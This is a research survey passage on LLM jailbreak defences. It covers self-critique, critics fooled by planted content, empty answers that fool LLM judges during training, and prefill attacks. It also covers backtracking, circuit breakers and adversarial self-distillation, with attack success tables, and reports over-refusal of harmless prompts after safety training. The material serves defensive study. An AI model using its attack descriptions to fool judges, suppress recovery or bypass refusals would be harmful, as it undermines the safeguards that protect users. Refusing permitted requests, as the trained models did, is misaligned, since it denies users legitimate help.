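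Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, have the model check its answer every 32 tokens as it writes and return to the last safe point if the check fails. The check compares the probabilities the model assigns to "harmful" and "harmless" as the next word. The method cut the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 77.5% to 5.9%. The attacks that Phan and colleagues list, including GCG and AutoDAN, are older than the defence. An attacker with the model's weights could add the probability of "harmless" to the attack's search objective, much as Zhan and colleagues did to beat detectors, and a convincing test would include that attack.

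### Finding the error is the hard part

Self-criticism lowered models' accuracy in early tests of reasoning, even without an attacker. Huang and colleagues asked models to solve a problem, review the solution and answer again. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

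Earlier studies had reported gains because they decided when to stop by checking against the correct answers, which a user who needs the model wouldn't have. With this check, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 97.5%, since the model revised only its wrong answers and could not spoil a right one.

A little algebra shows why self-criticism can hurt a good model. If its accuracy is $a$, and the review breaks a share $b$ of its right answers and fixes a share $f$ of its wrong ones, the new accuracy is

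$$a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

Self-criticism improves accuracy only if $f/b$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the share of first answers that are right, $f$ is the share of wrong answers the review fixes, and $b$ is the share of right answers it breaks. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, $a/(1-a)$ is about 21, so if the review breaks more than 4.7% of the right answers, accuracy falls even if it fixes every wrong one. On the jailbreak test, where only 5% of the drafts were acceptable, $a/(1-a)$ is about 0.05, so almost any critic that objects often will look useful. This may explain much of the difference between the two results.

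Some of the reported gains also came from extra computation. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate each other's answers, which raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 83.0% using nine responses per problem. A majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

A 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues reported that models can often repair a mistake if someone tells them where it is, but struggle to find it themselves. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) described a "blind spot", in which models correct an error in someone else's text but miss the same error in their own. It attributed the gap to a shortage of self-correction examples in the training data.

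Giving the critique a fixed structure doesn't necessarily help. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 100 difficult questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. The model was told that its answer was wrong and had to choose a cause from five categories in a fixed format. Its accuracy was 38%, compared with 50% when it criticised itself freely, although this difference could be due to chance. In 96 of the 100 first diagnoses, the model gave the formatting of its answer as the cause. In 58 cases, it repeated that diagnosis until it ran out of attempts.

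### When the writer and the critic fail together

Suppose a writer makes a mistake on 10% of inputs and a critic would miss a mistake on 10%. If these failures are independent, a mistake goes undetected on 1% of inputs. If the same inputs cause both failures, a mistake goes undetected on 10%, and the critic catches none of the writer's mistakes.

Writer and critic don't have to influence each other to fail together. Say one input in ten is misleading, and on those inputs each of them fails 91% of the time. On all other inputs, each fails 1% of the time. Their overall failure rates are still 10%, but the system fails on

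$$0.1 \times 0.91^2 + 0.9 \times 0.01^2 \approx 8.3\%$$

of inputs. An attacker who sends only misleading inputs succeeds 83% of the time. A tester should therefore measure how often the critic misses the writer's actual mistakes, including those that an attack has caused. The critic's average miss rate can be far too optimistic.

When one model both writes and criticises an answer, there are two reasons to expect shared failures. The critic has the same weights as the writer, and it usually reads the same text, including whatever the attacker put there. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) reports experiments that help to separate these two causes. Wang planted false facts, preferences, instructions and personas in the text and tools that models worked with. One planted preference was to recommend the programming language Python every time. A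 response counted as contaminated if it reflected the planted material.

In one experiment, Wang told the models to verify, before responding, that they hadn't adopted any planted preference or instruction.

| Model | Runs per condition | Contaminated, no defence | Contaminated, with self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 75% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 | 70% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20 | 100% | 80% |
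| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 | 100% | 55% |

The increase for Claude Sonnet 4 is two runs out of 20, so it is weak evidence that self-reflection does harm. The GPT-4o-mini result is firmer and shows no benefit, while Gemini clearly improved. A good result with self-reflection on one model may therefore not hold for another.

Wang also tested a critic that ran in a context without the planted material. Across eight models, with 20 runs per condition, this critic reduced contamination by 20% to 79% (median 36.5%). Many failures remained, probably in part because a critic looking for false statements has no grounds to object to a preference for Python. Comparing the responses with outside references worked better, eliminating contamination in five of the eight models. Wang treats this as an upper limit, because the references dated from before the contamination and a real system may not have such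 references.

### Errors in the model's own voice

How closely a model checks a claim can also depend on where the claim appears. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning. They kept the problems on which the model carried on without correcting the error, then asked it to audit its work. In some runs, they also presented the same claim, character for character, as a message from the user, the output of a tool or an entry in the system's memory.

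| Model, 30 maths problems each | Flagged the error in its own reasoning | Flagged it as a memory entry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 77% | 93% |

The models evidently could recognise these errors. Telling Qwen2.5-72B to distrust its earlier thoughts didn't get it to do so reliably, and the three warnings Chen and colleagues tried produced rates of 0%, 3% and 23%. Chen and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to respond to messages from others but gives them little practice in rejecting their own thoughts. The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so the audit improved their answers less than the table suggests.

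gpt-oss-20B works through extended reasoning before it answers, and it flagged its own errors far more often than the two 70-billion-parameter models. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, flagged all of them in a smaller check. The poor results from 2023 may therefore not apply to models trained to reason at length, whose corrections take place within the reasoning itself.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues measured how often a wrong claim ended up in the final answer. Qwen2.5-72B adopted the claim in 83% of 30 maths problems when the claim appeared in the model's own reasoning. When it came from an external source, the rate was at most 3.3%, no higher than when no claim was planted.

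Chen and colleagues removed most of this resistance by adding one instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it. The adoption rate rose from 3.3% to 70%, which shows that the resistance depends on the surrounding instructions. They put the instruction in the request that followed the memory entry, so the result doesn't establish that it would work if an attacker could only hide it inside the memory.

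The obvious way for an attacker to exploit a model's reliance on its own words is a prefill, where the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer and forces it to continue from them. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested whether models detected this afterwards. They used 1,085 harmful requests and ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer was intended or accidental.

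When a prefill changed whether a model refused, the models described an average of 25.3% of the resulting answers as intended. Qwen3-14B distinguished best between prefilled and ordinary answers, but it still described 12.7% of the prefilled ones as intended. The results depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the answer, three of the Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not someone had.

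Nguyen and colleagues also found evidence that models use some of the same internal mechanisms to recognise their own answers and to refuse requests. They removed a direction associated with refusal from the activations of six models. The difference between how often the models identified ordinary answers and prefilled ones as their own then shrank to nearly zero. Removing a random direction also reduced the difference in some models, so the effect isn't exclusive to the refusal direction. Still, an attack that suppresses refusal could plausibly also weaken a model's later judgement of its answer.

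Training models to recognise prefilled answers improved recognition in all six of the trained models with at least 8 billion parameters, but it also made most of the trained models more likely to comply with a prefill. The largest increase in attack success was 28.6 percentage points, in Gemma-3-27B. Nguyen and colleagues recommend an independent guardrail, such as a separate screening model, instead of relying on a model's report about itself.

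### Inputs that fool a model used as a judge

Developers use model judges in training as well as in evaluations, and in training the judge's verdict serves as the reward. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in such judges when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and was producing stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these answers as correct, so maximising the reward had produced an attack that nobody designed.

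The judge's task looked easy. It received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and only had to say whether the response matched. Zhao and colleagues tested ten empty responses, which were either stock phrases or no more than a space or punctuation mark. On questions from a mix of subjects, judges accepted them at these rates:

| Judge | Average over ten empty responses | Most successful response |
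|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The attack requires almost no resources and no access to the judge's weights. The larger Qwen model was much easier to fool than the smaller one, possibly because a capable judge starts solving the question itself and approves its own solution instead of grading the response. This would fit the finding that leaving the question out of the judge's prompt made the attack much less effective.

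Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help and sometimes made things worse. Voting can backfire because it strengthens whichever verdict is already more likely, which helps an attacker who can push the judge's error rate above one half. Assuming independent verdicts, if a judge wrongly accepts a response 30% of the time, a majority of five accepts it 16% of the time. If the judge wrongly accepts it 70% of the time, the majority accepts it 84% of the time.

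Zhao and colleagues retrained the judge as a defence. They took the opening sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, which usually only restate the problem, labelled them as wrong answers and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted none of the ten empty responses on the mixed-subject questions. It also agreed closely with human graders, so the training hadn't made it reject everything. On a second set of questions, a larger version still accepted about 5% of responses consisting of a single punctuation mark.

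The ten test responses did not appear in the training data, but Zhao and colleagues had chosen them before they built the new judge. The test was therefore static, and its result gives little evidence of how well the retrained judge would resist a search directed at it. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) ran a search of this kind, looking for short sequences of tokens that flip a judge's yes-or-no verdict, and found many. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists attacks on judges during training and in use.

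Other defences screen the judge's input without changing the judge. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, splitting the input into different tokens and combining the votes of several judges are partial remedies. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested prompt injections against judges, with 200 trials per model. Checks for unusual text, filters for instructions and content moderation each let through a significant share of the attacks found by an adaptive search. Combining them improved protection but did not solve the problem.

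Attacks are hard to catch partly because they differ in kind. A filter can recognise an injected command by its wording, but some attacks contain no command and only make a bad answer look good. To catch those, the same study recommends comparing the verdicts of several different models. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, which a tester can check by tuning an attack against all of them at once.

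## Testing whether a model can turn back from a harmful answer

A critic normally reads a finished draft, but a model can also try to notice a harmful answer while it is still writing and turn back halfway. How hard this is depends on how language models write. They produce one token at a time. At each step, the model reads the request and the answer so far, calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. For a request $x$, the probability of the token at position $t$ is

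$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

An ordinary model can't delete a token, and it calculates the odds of each new token from the earlier ones in the same way no matter who wrote them. Prefills, the forced openings described in the previous section, exploit this. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can use them, and some companies have offered them as a feature for steering answers.

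### Safety training that stops after a few words

Safety training often takes a shortcut, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). It can get most of its effect by changing only the opening of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model, began its responses to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. The same model before safety training answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When Qi and colleagues started its responses with the first few words of a refusal, that share fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase, because the model had learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal.

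Qi and colleagues compared the two versions' next-token probabilities at each position of a harmful answer to see whether real training does this. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

Two features of the usual training explain the pattern. People who write example answers never write half a harmful answer and then a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model on answers it wrote itself. Once the model starts its answer to nearly every harmful request with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one.

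In an extreme case, a model could pass every ordinary test and still never turn back from a harmful answer once it had started. Suppose the model gives the first token of the answer a probability of 0, but would finish the answer with certainty after that token. The probability of the whole answer is $0 \times 1 = 0$, so it never appears in ordinary tests, but an attacker who supplies the first token gets it every time.

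Real models are less extreme. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 42.1% of the requests when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already written for it, and to 57.0% when the first 40 were. Attackers who can't write the opening themselves can still make the model more likely to produce a harmful opening. GCG, the gradient search described earlier, usually looks for a string that makes the model start by agreeing, and the model then writes the rest of the answer.

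A model given a prefill still seems to recognize that the request is harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that the model represents the request as harmful just as strongly as it does the requests it refuses. Blocking the early part of the answer from attending to the prefill raised refusals by 21 percentage points, and blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere did not. A model without safety training depended on the prefill in the same way, so the cause is probably language models' general tendency to continue whatever text they have.

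Newer models still have this weakness. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six developers and got harmful answers from all of them. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones.

### Training on recovery examples

The simplest repair is to add the examples that training had left out, in which the model refuses after starting a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to refuse straight away half the time, and after between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. They also included harmless requests with the model's original answers, so that its behaviour on such requests wouldn't change.

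| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, a second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The prefills in this test were no longer than those in the training examples. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer ones, up to 2,500 tokens. With 500-token prefills, models with recovery training refused only about 40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted short prefills well, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Recovery training had helped models correct themselves after longer prefills, but an attacker could still overcome it by making the prefill longer.

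Zhang, Estornell and colleagues suggest rechecking the answer about every 100 tokens. Their software copies the answer so far, adds the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, which is where the model learned to refuse, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original continues. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens. Asking a model outright whether its answer so far was harmful also worked well on one Gemma model, but it raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that sound harmful from 14.0% to 20.6%.

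Such a check is software around the model, so people who run the weights themselves can leave it out. Behavior learned in training is harder to remove, but how much it helps varies a lot between models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that cut the average success rate of prefills on five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. On Llama3-8B, prefills still succeeded at least 83.5% of the time.

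### Discarding the draft

Recovery training leaves the harmful opening in the answer. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) added a reset token to the model's vocabulary so that it could remove that opening. When the model produces this token, the surrounding software deletes the answer so far, and the user sees only what comes after. The model can still read the deleted draft, which may help it write a safer answer.

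The first of two training stages used unsafe openings followed by the reset token and a safe answer. The second used pairs of answers in which resetting was better after an unsafe opening and worse after a safe one. The first stage alone had little effect, and Llama-3-8B used the token on only 0.2% of harmful requests. After the second stage, that figure rose to 49.9%. The model's rate of unsafe answers without any attack was then 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets.

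This method already handles static attacks that make the model begin a harmful answer, so Zhang, Chi and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack. It searches for a string that makes the harmful answer likely and keeps the probability of a reset below about 0.7% at every position. If the model writes the target text but resets later, the attack adds the extra text to its target and searches again. The attack ran for up to an hour per request on a high-end GPU, using about four times the computation of an ordinary GCG attack.

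| Attack | Gemma-2-2B, no resets | Gemma-2-2B, with resets | Llama-3-8B, no resets | Llama-3-8B, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| Adaptive GCG | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |
| AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |

These figures are the shares of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded. On Gemma, the adaptive attack did slightly worse than ordinary GCG despite its larger budget, which suggests that its search worked poorly and that a better one might succeed more often. AutoDAN, which does not take resets into account, did better than both. A fair summary of the defence would use the highest success rates, 60% and 37%. Zhang, Chi and colleagues conclude that all their models are far from adequately robust.

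Repeated sampling helps the attacker here too. With ten random samples per request and no other attack, Llama with resets gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of requests, up from 2.8% with one sample. With ten samples, the model without resets did so for 66% of requests.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues assumed that an attacker couldn't change the probability of the reset token, which is reasonable for a company's online service. But someone with the model's weights could block the token completely. When the researchers sharply lowered its probability themselves, to see how much computing time this would save, unsafe answers doubled.

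### Learning to backtrack by trial and error

A full reset is wasteful if a long and useful answer contains one bad sentence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained models to name the kind of violation and the number of tokens to delete. The software removes that many tokens from what the user sees, and the model continues the answer from there.

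The model first learned from 300,000 examples in which a harmful passage interrupted a good answer. In the next stage, it wrote its own answers and a critic scored them:

| What the model did | Score |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Left a violation in the answer | −1 |
| Deleted a violation and continued well | +1 |
| Deleted a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
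| Deleted text that was safe | −0.5 |

If the chance of a violation is $p$ and repairs always succeed, leaving the text alone scores $1 - 2p$ on average and backtracking scores $p - 0.5(1-p)$. Backtracking scores higher when $p$ is above 3/7, or about 43%. A repaired violation also scores the same as an answer that was safe throughout, so training does not directly discourage harmful openings that the model later deletes.

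Sel and colleagues tested models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on a set of harmful requests. Attacks succeeded against these models 1% to 2% of the time, compared with 24% to 28% for ordinary models. When the researchers inserted harmful text into the middle of an answer, attacks succeeded 3% to 7% of the time, compared with 68% to 81% for ordinary models. A weaker critic, which judged 82% of validation cases correctly instead of about 98%, made only a small difference.

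They also stopped one model from producing the backtracking tokens. Its attack success rate on the harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%, close to the 22% for a model with similar reinforcement learning but no backtracking. Most of the protection therefore came from the deletion step. Someone who runs the weights could easily attack the model in the same way.

The evidence on GCG is harder to interpret. GCG's success rate was 4.7% on one set of requests and 4.3% on another, and neither rate changed under the adaptive attack of Zhang, Chi and colleagues. That could mean that the defence is strong or that the adaptive attack was too weak to find anything new. The comparison figures for an undefended model, 65.6% and 36.5%, match those that Qi and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Sel and colleagues trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, so the baseline may come from a different model, and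 the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Circuit breakers

The methods above teach a model to write something different after it has started a harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to make the model unable to continue. They reasoned that many different attacks lead to the same harmful answers, and therefore to similar activations inside the network, so a defence that disrupts those activations wouldn't need to recognise the attack.

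Training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original model. It pushes the activations in certain layers towards a right angle to the original ones on harmful answers, which removes the information the later layers would use. It keeps the activations close to the original on ordinary conversations and refusals. After this training, a model that starts a harmful answer typically starts producing nonsense partway through.

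Prefills succeeded on 84.9% of harmful requests against Llama-3-8B before this training and 3.3% after it. Across ten tests, including one with no attack, the average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Zou and colleagues also tested the agent equivalent of a prefill by forcing an AI agent to begin its reply with the name of a function to call. The training reduced harmful actions in this test by more than 80%. Refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

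None of these attacks targeted the disrupted activations with a search designed for this defence. Nasr and colleagues later broke the defence in every test case. Simpler attacks also succeeded in a re-test described below.

### Recovery probability

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, separate two abilities that an ordinary safety test mixes together. One is starting with a refusal. The other is recovery, which means turning back after the answer has started to comply. They measure the second with the recovery probability. For a model with weights $\theta$, a request $x$ and an opening $w$, it is

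$$r_\theta(x, w) = \Pr\big[\text{the finished answer refuses } x \;\big|\; x, w\big]$$

With an empty opening, this is the ordinary refusal rate. For any opening, it is an average over the possible next tokens $v$:

$$r_\theta(x, w) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, w)\; r_\theta(x, w + v)$$

Here $w + v$ is the opening with one more token. Suppose two models open with a refusal 99% of the time and agree to help 1% of the time. After agreeing, the first always turns back and refuses, and the second never does. Without a prefill, their refusal rates are 100% and 99%, so a tester with a hundred requests could hardly tell them apart. If the tester prefills each response with an agreement to help, the refusal rates are 100% and 0%.

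Adversarial training, which attacks a model and trains it to refuse the attacked requests, can leave recovery just as uncertain. It usually gives the model a fixed refusal to copy, and the training score depends only on the model's probabilities at each position of that refusal. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two models can have the same score even if one always recovers from a compliant opening and the other never does, as long as training never includes that opening.

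Some methods also penalise harmful answers. Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), an earlier method from 2026, lowers the probability of each next token in a stored harmful answer. If the stored answer continues with "First" and training reduces the probability of that word to zero, the model may refuse or may continue with "Begin by". The training score is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model can turn back from a harmful answer.

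These proofs assume that a model's probabilities after one opening can change independently of those after another. In a real network, the same weights produce both, so learning to refuse after one opening usually has some effect on what follows others. The proofs therefore show only what the training score can't guarantee, and a model's actual behavior has to be tested. In one such test, Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave a DAT-trained Qwen2.5-14B eight tokens of a compliant answer. It no longer refused explicitly, but usually stopped writing or repeated itself, and in a minority of cases it complied. The training had also made its refusals very uniform. Of 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests, 99.66% were identical.

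### A copy that sees the clean request

Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) tries to train recovery at the places where the model goes wrong. Its teacher is a frozen copy of the same model. The student sees the attacked request, while the teacher sees the original one, which it can usually refuse. Each round works like this:

1. Five kinds of attack make about 228,000 attempts on 100 training requests, and the successful ones form a pool.
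2. The student receives an attacked request from the pool and writes an answer.
3. A judge model scores the answer, and only harmful answers go on to the next step.
4. The teacher receives the original request and the student's answer up to each position, and calculates its own probabilities for the next token.
5. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position.
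6. At the end of the round, the trained student becomes the new student and the new teacher, and the attacks start again.

The student therefore receives feedback on its own harmful openings rather than on openings from another source. For Llama-3-8B, the teacher was also told that the request was harmful and that it must refuse.

The difference between the two sets of probabilities at one position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With $p$ for the student and $q$ for the teacher, it is

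$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

A simple example has only two possible next tokens, one that continues the harmful answer and one that turns back. If the student continues with a probability of 0.9 and the teacher with 0.1, the divergence is 1.76. Once training has lowered the student's probability to 0.2, the divergence is 0.04. The formula weights each token by the student's probability, so it most heavily penalises tokens that the student is likely to write and the teacher is unlikely to write.

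Training on harmful requests alone would teach the model to refuse everything. ASD therefore includes a benign anchor, in which both copies receive the same harmless request and the student has to stay close to the teacher.

### What the bound guarantees

Let $K$ be the divergence between the student's and the teacher's whole continuations after an opening $w$. It equals the sum of the divergences at all later positions, averaged over the answers the student might write. If $\tilde{x}$ is the attacked request and $\theta_0$ are the teacher's weights, then

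$$\big|\,r_\theta(\tilde{x}, w) - r_{\theta_0}(x, w)\,\big| \le \sqrt{K/2}$$

To prove this, we sort all continuations into those that refuse and those that don't. Grouping outcomes this way can't increase the divergence. For two yes-or-no events with probabilities $P$ and $Q$, the divergence is at least $2(P-Q)^2$. So $2(P-Q)^2 \le K$, and rearranging gives the bound.

If $K = 0.02$, the two recovery probabilities differ by at most 0.1, so if the teacher recovers 95% of the time, the student recovers at least 85% of the time. If $K = 2$, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

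Because $K$ is a sum over tokens, it is hard to keep small for long answers. Over 200 tokens, an average divergence of 0.0001 per token gives $K = 0.02$, and an average of 0.01 gives $K = 2$. The bound also limits how much more often the student can recover than the teacher. If the teacher recovers 5% of the time and $K = 0.02$, the student recovers at most 15% of the time.

The training score differs from $K$ because it averages over the positions in an answer instead of adding them up, treats all tokens outside the teacher's 100 most likely as one, and counts only harmful answers. A low score therefore doesn't prove that $K$ is small, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues don't present their experiments as a test of the bound. The bound explains why the method could work, but evidence that it does work has to come from testing it against attacks.

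### Results against known attacks

The test used five attacks on 100 harmful requests that did not appear in training. Three were GCG, Best-of-N, and PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request. The fourth used a diffusion language model to write 1,024 prompts per request, and the fifth sent the plain request 1,000 times. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which any of the five succeeded at least once. The last column gives the share of prompts the model answered out of 250 from XSTest, a collection of safe requests that sound dangerous.

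| Model and defence | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 91% | 92% | 99% | 29% | 98% | 100% | 84.0% |
| DAT | 6% | 35% | 1% | 1% | 11% | 44% | 50.0% |
| ASD | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1% | 11% | 14% | 31.2% |
| DAT, then ASD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 59% | 70% | 100% | 37% | 99% | 100% | 80.0% |
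| DAT | 2% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 47% | 42.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 48% | 59% | 14% | 92% | 98% | 79.2% |
| ASD | 0% | 0% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 8% | 44.0% |

A fall from 100% to 14% or 8% is large, and the standard is strict, since a single success in thousands of attempts counts. Circuit breakers look much weaker here than in their original tests. Their good score on harmless prompts is also less impressive because Zou and colleagues had used XSTest in training to preserve normal behaviour.

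ASD's advantage over DAT depends heavily on the PAIR attack. Without it, the "any attack" figure on Qwen would be 11% or 12% for ASD and somewhere between 11% and 19% for DAT. DAT's developers had reported only 18% on Qwen and 36% on Llama, with a version of PAIR that rarely succeeded. The stronger version is a legitimate test, but ASD's training included successful PAIR attacks, whereas DAT's training prompts came from a diffusion model.

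The Llama result may also look slightly better than it should. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained for ten rounds and reported the seventh because it had the lowest "any attack" figure, 8%. The last two rounds scored 14% and 16%. The team ran each training configuration once, so nobody knows how much the figures would change with a different random start. The combined method's 1% is one request in 100, which is compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

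Direct tests of recovery favored ASD over DAT on Qwen but not on Llama. After a prefill of eight tokens from a compliant answer, the ASD-trained Qwen still refused explicitly in a substantial share of cases, while the DAT-trained Qwen no longer did. One answer, forced to begin by offering a script to track people secretly, went on to call the offer a joke. ASD's advantage on Qwen shrank as the prefill grew. The two Llama models each complied 9% of the time after eight tokens, but the DAT-trained model refused explicitly in 16% of cases, compared with 6% for the ASD-trained one. The longest prefill tested was 16 tokens, far short of the hundreds that defeated earlier recovery training.

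### The cost in harmless requests

Making the models more robust also made them refuse far more harmless prompts. Qwen answered 84.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts before the change and 31.2% after it, while Llama's rate fell from 80.0% to 44.0%. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests barely changed, with Qwen's falling from 78.9% to 78.2% on one of them, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the increase in refusals.

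Alarming words seem to trigger many of the new refusals. On Qwen, the refusal rate rose from 8% to 68% for prompts that use a word like "kill" in a second, harmless sense, and from 4% to 64% for figurative language. When asked how to terminate a Python process, the model called the request inappropriate and then gave the commands.

The benign anchor keeps the model answering most harmless prompts. After one round of training without it, Llama answered none of the 250 harmless prompts, and attacks succeeded on only 1% of requests. With the anchor, it answered 75.6% of the harmless prompts, but attacks succeeded on 98% of requests. The low attack success rate without the anchor is therefore weak evidence that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

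The Llama comparison with DAT is the best evidence that ASD doesn't just make a model refuse more often. Attacks succeeded 8% of the time with ASD and 47% with DAT, and the ASD model answered slightly more of the harmless prompts. The Llama anchor included 500 safe requests that resemble harmful ones, which probably helped. On Qwen, whose anchor had no such requests, the ASD model was safer than the DAT model but answered far fewer harmless prompts.

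Both models are small by current standards, and the method can correct only the failures that its attacks find. By the last round on Qwen, the attacks had produced 11 usable successes on 9 of the 100 training requests, so the model had little left to learn from. A new kind of attack could produce harmful openings that the model had never practised turning back from. The model had also seen most of the test attacks in training, and none of them tried to suppress recovery throughout the answer, as the adaptive attack on the reset token did. Such an attack could only raise the 14% and 8% rates.

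## Testing correction by longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and many companies show the user only the answer. A developer can let the model reason for longer, which increases its inference-time computation, the computing it does while answering. If the model begins to plan a harmful answer, it can notice the problem as it reasons and refuse before the user sees anything. A chain of several thousand words gives it many chances to do this, compared with only a few in self-critique after a draft.

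Extra steps can also lead a model away from a refusal. Suppose that at each step, a model heading for a harmful answer has a chance $a$ of switching to a refusal, and a model heading for a refusal has a chance $b$ of switching back. After many steps, the share of refusals approaches

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

regardless of where the model started. With $a = 5\%$ and $b = 1\%$, this limit is 83%, and a model that starts at 35% reaches 69% after 20 steps. If the attacker's text swaps the two chances, the limit is 17%, and a model that starts at 95% drops to 39% after 20 steps. In this toy model, longer reasoning strengthens whichever tendency is stronger under attack. A tester therefore has to find out which one that is for each kind of attack.

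### Tests on OpenAI's first reasoning models

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. They changed only how much the models reasoned and didn't train them against the attacks.

Most of the tasks had an unambiguous rule. In one, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model answered 42, added 1 to the correct answer or multiplied it by 7. In another, the model answered a question using a web page that contained planted instructions to print a fixed word.

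The simplest attack on the maths tasks was a static one that filled the marked passage with examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. For any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The web page attack's success rate also fell to zero in most settings. In some maths tasks the success rate rose before it fell, apparently because a model that reasoned very little couldn't follow the attacker's instructions either.

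Zaremba and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. In one, a second language model made up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. Another required white-box access and optimised "soft tokens", numerical inputs that needn't correspond to real words. Longer reasoning helped against soft tokens in nearly all tasks, but an attacker who could use several of them without restriction still succeeded almost every time.

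Forty people then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers also tested each level on the 80 prompts from the other four.

| Result | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
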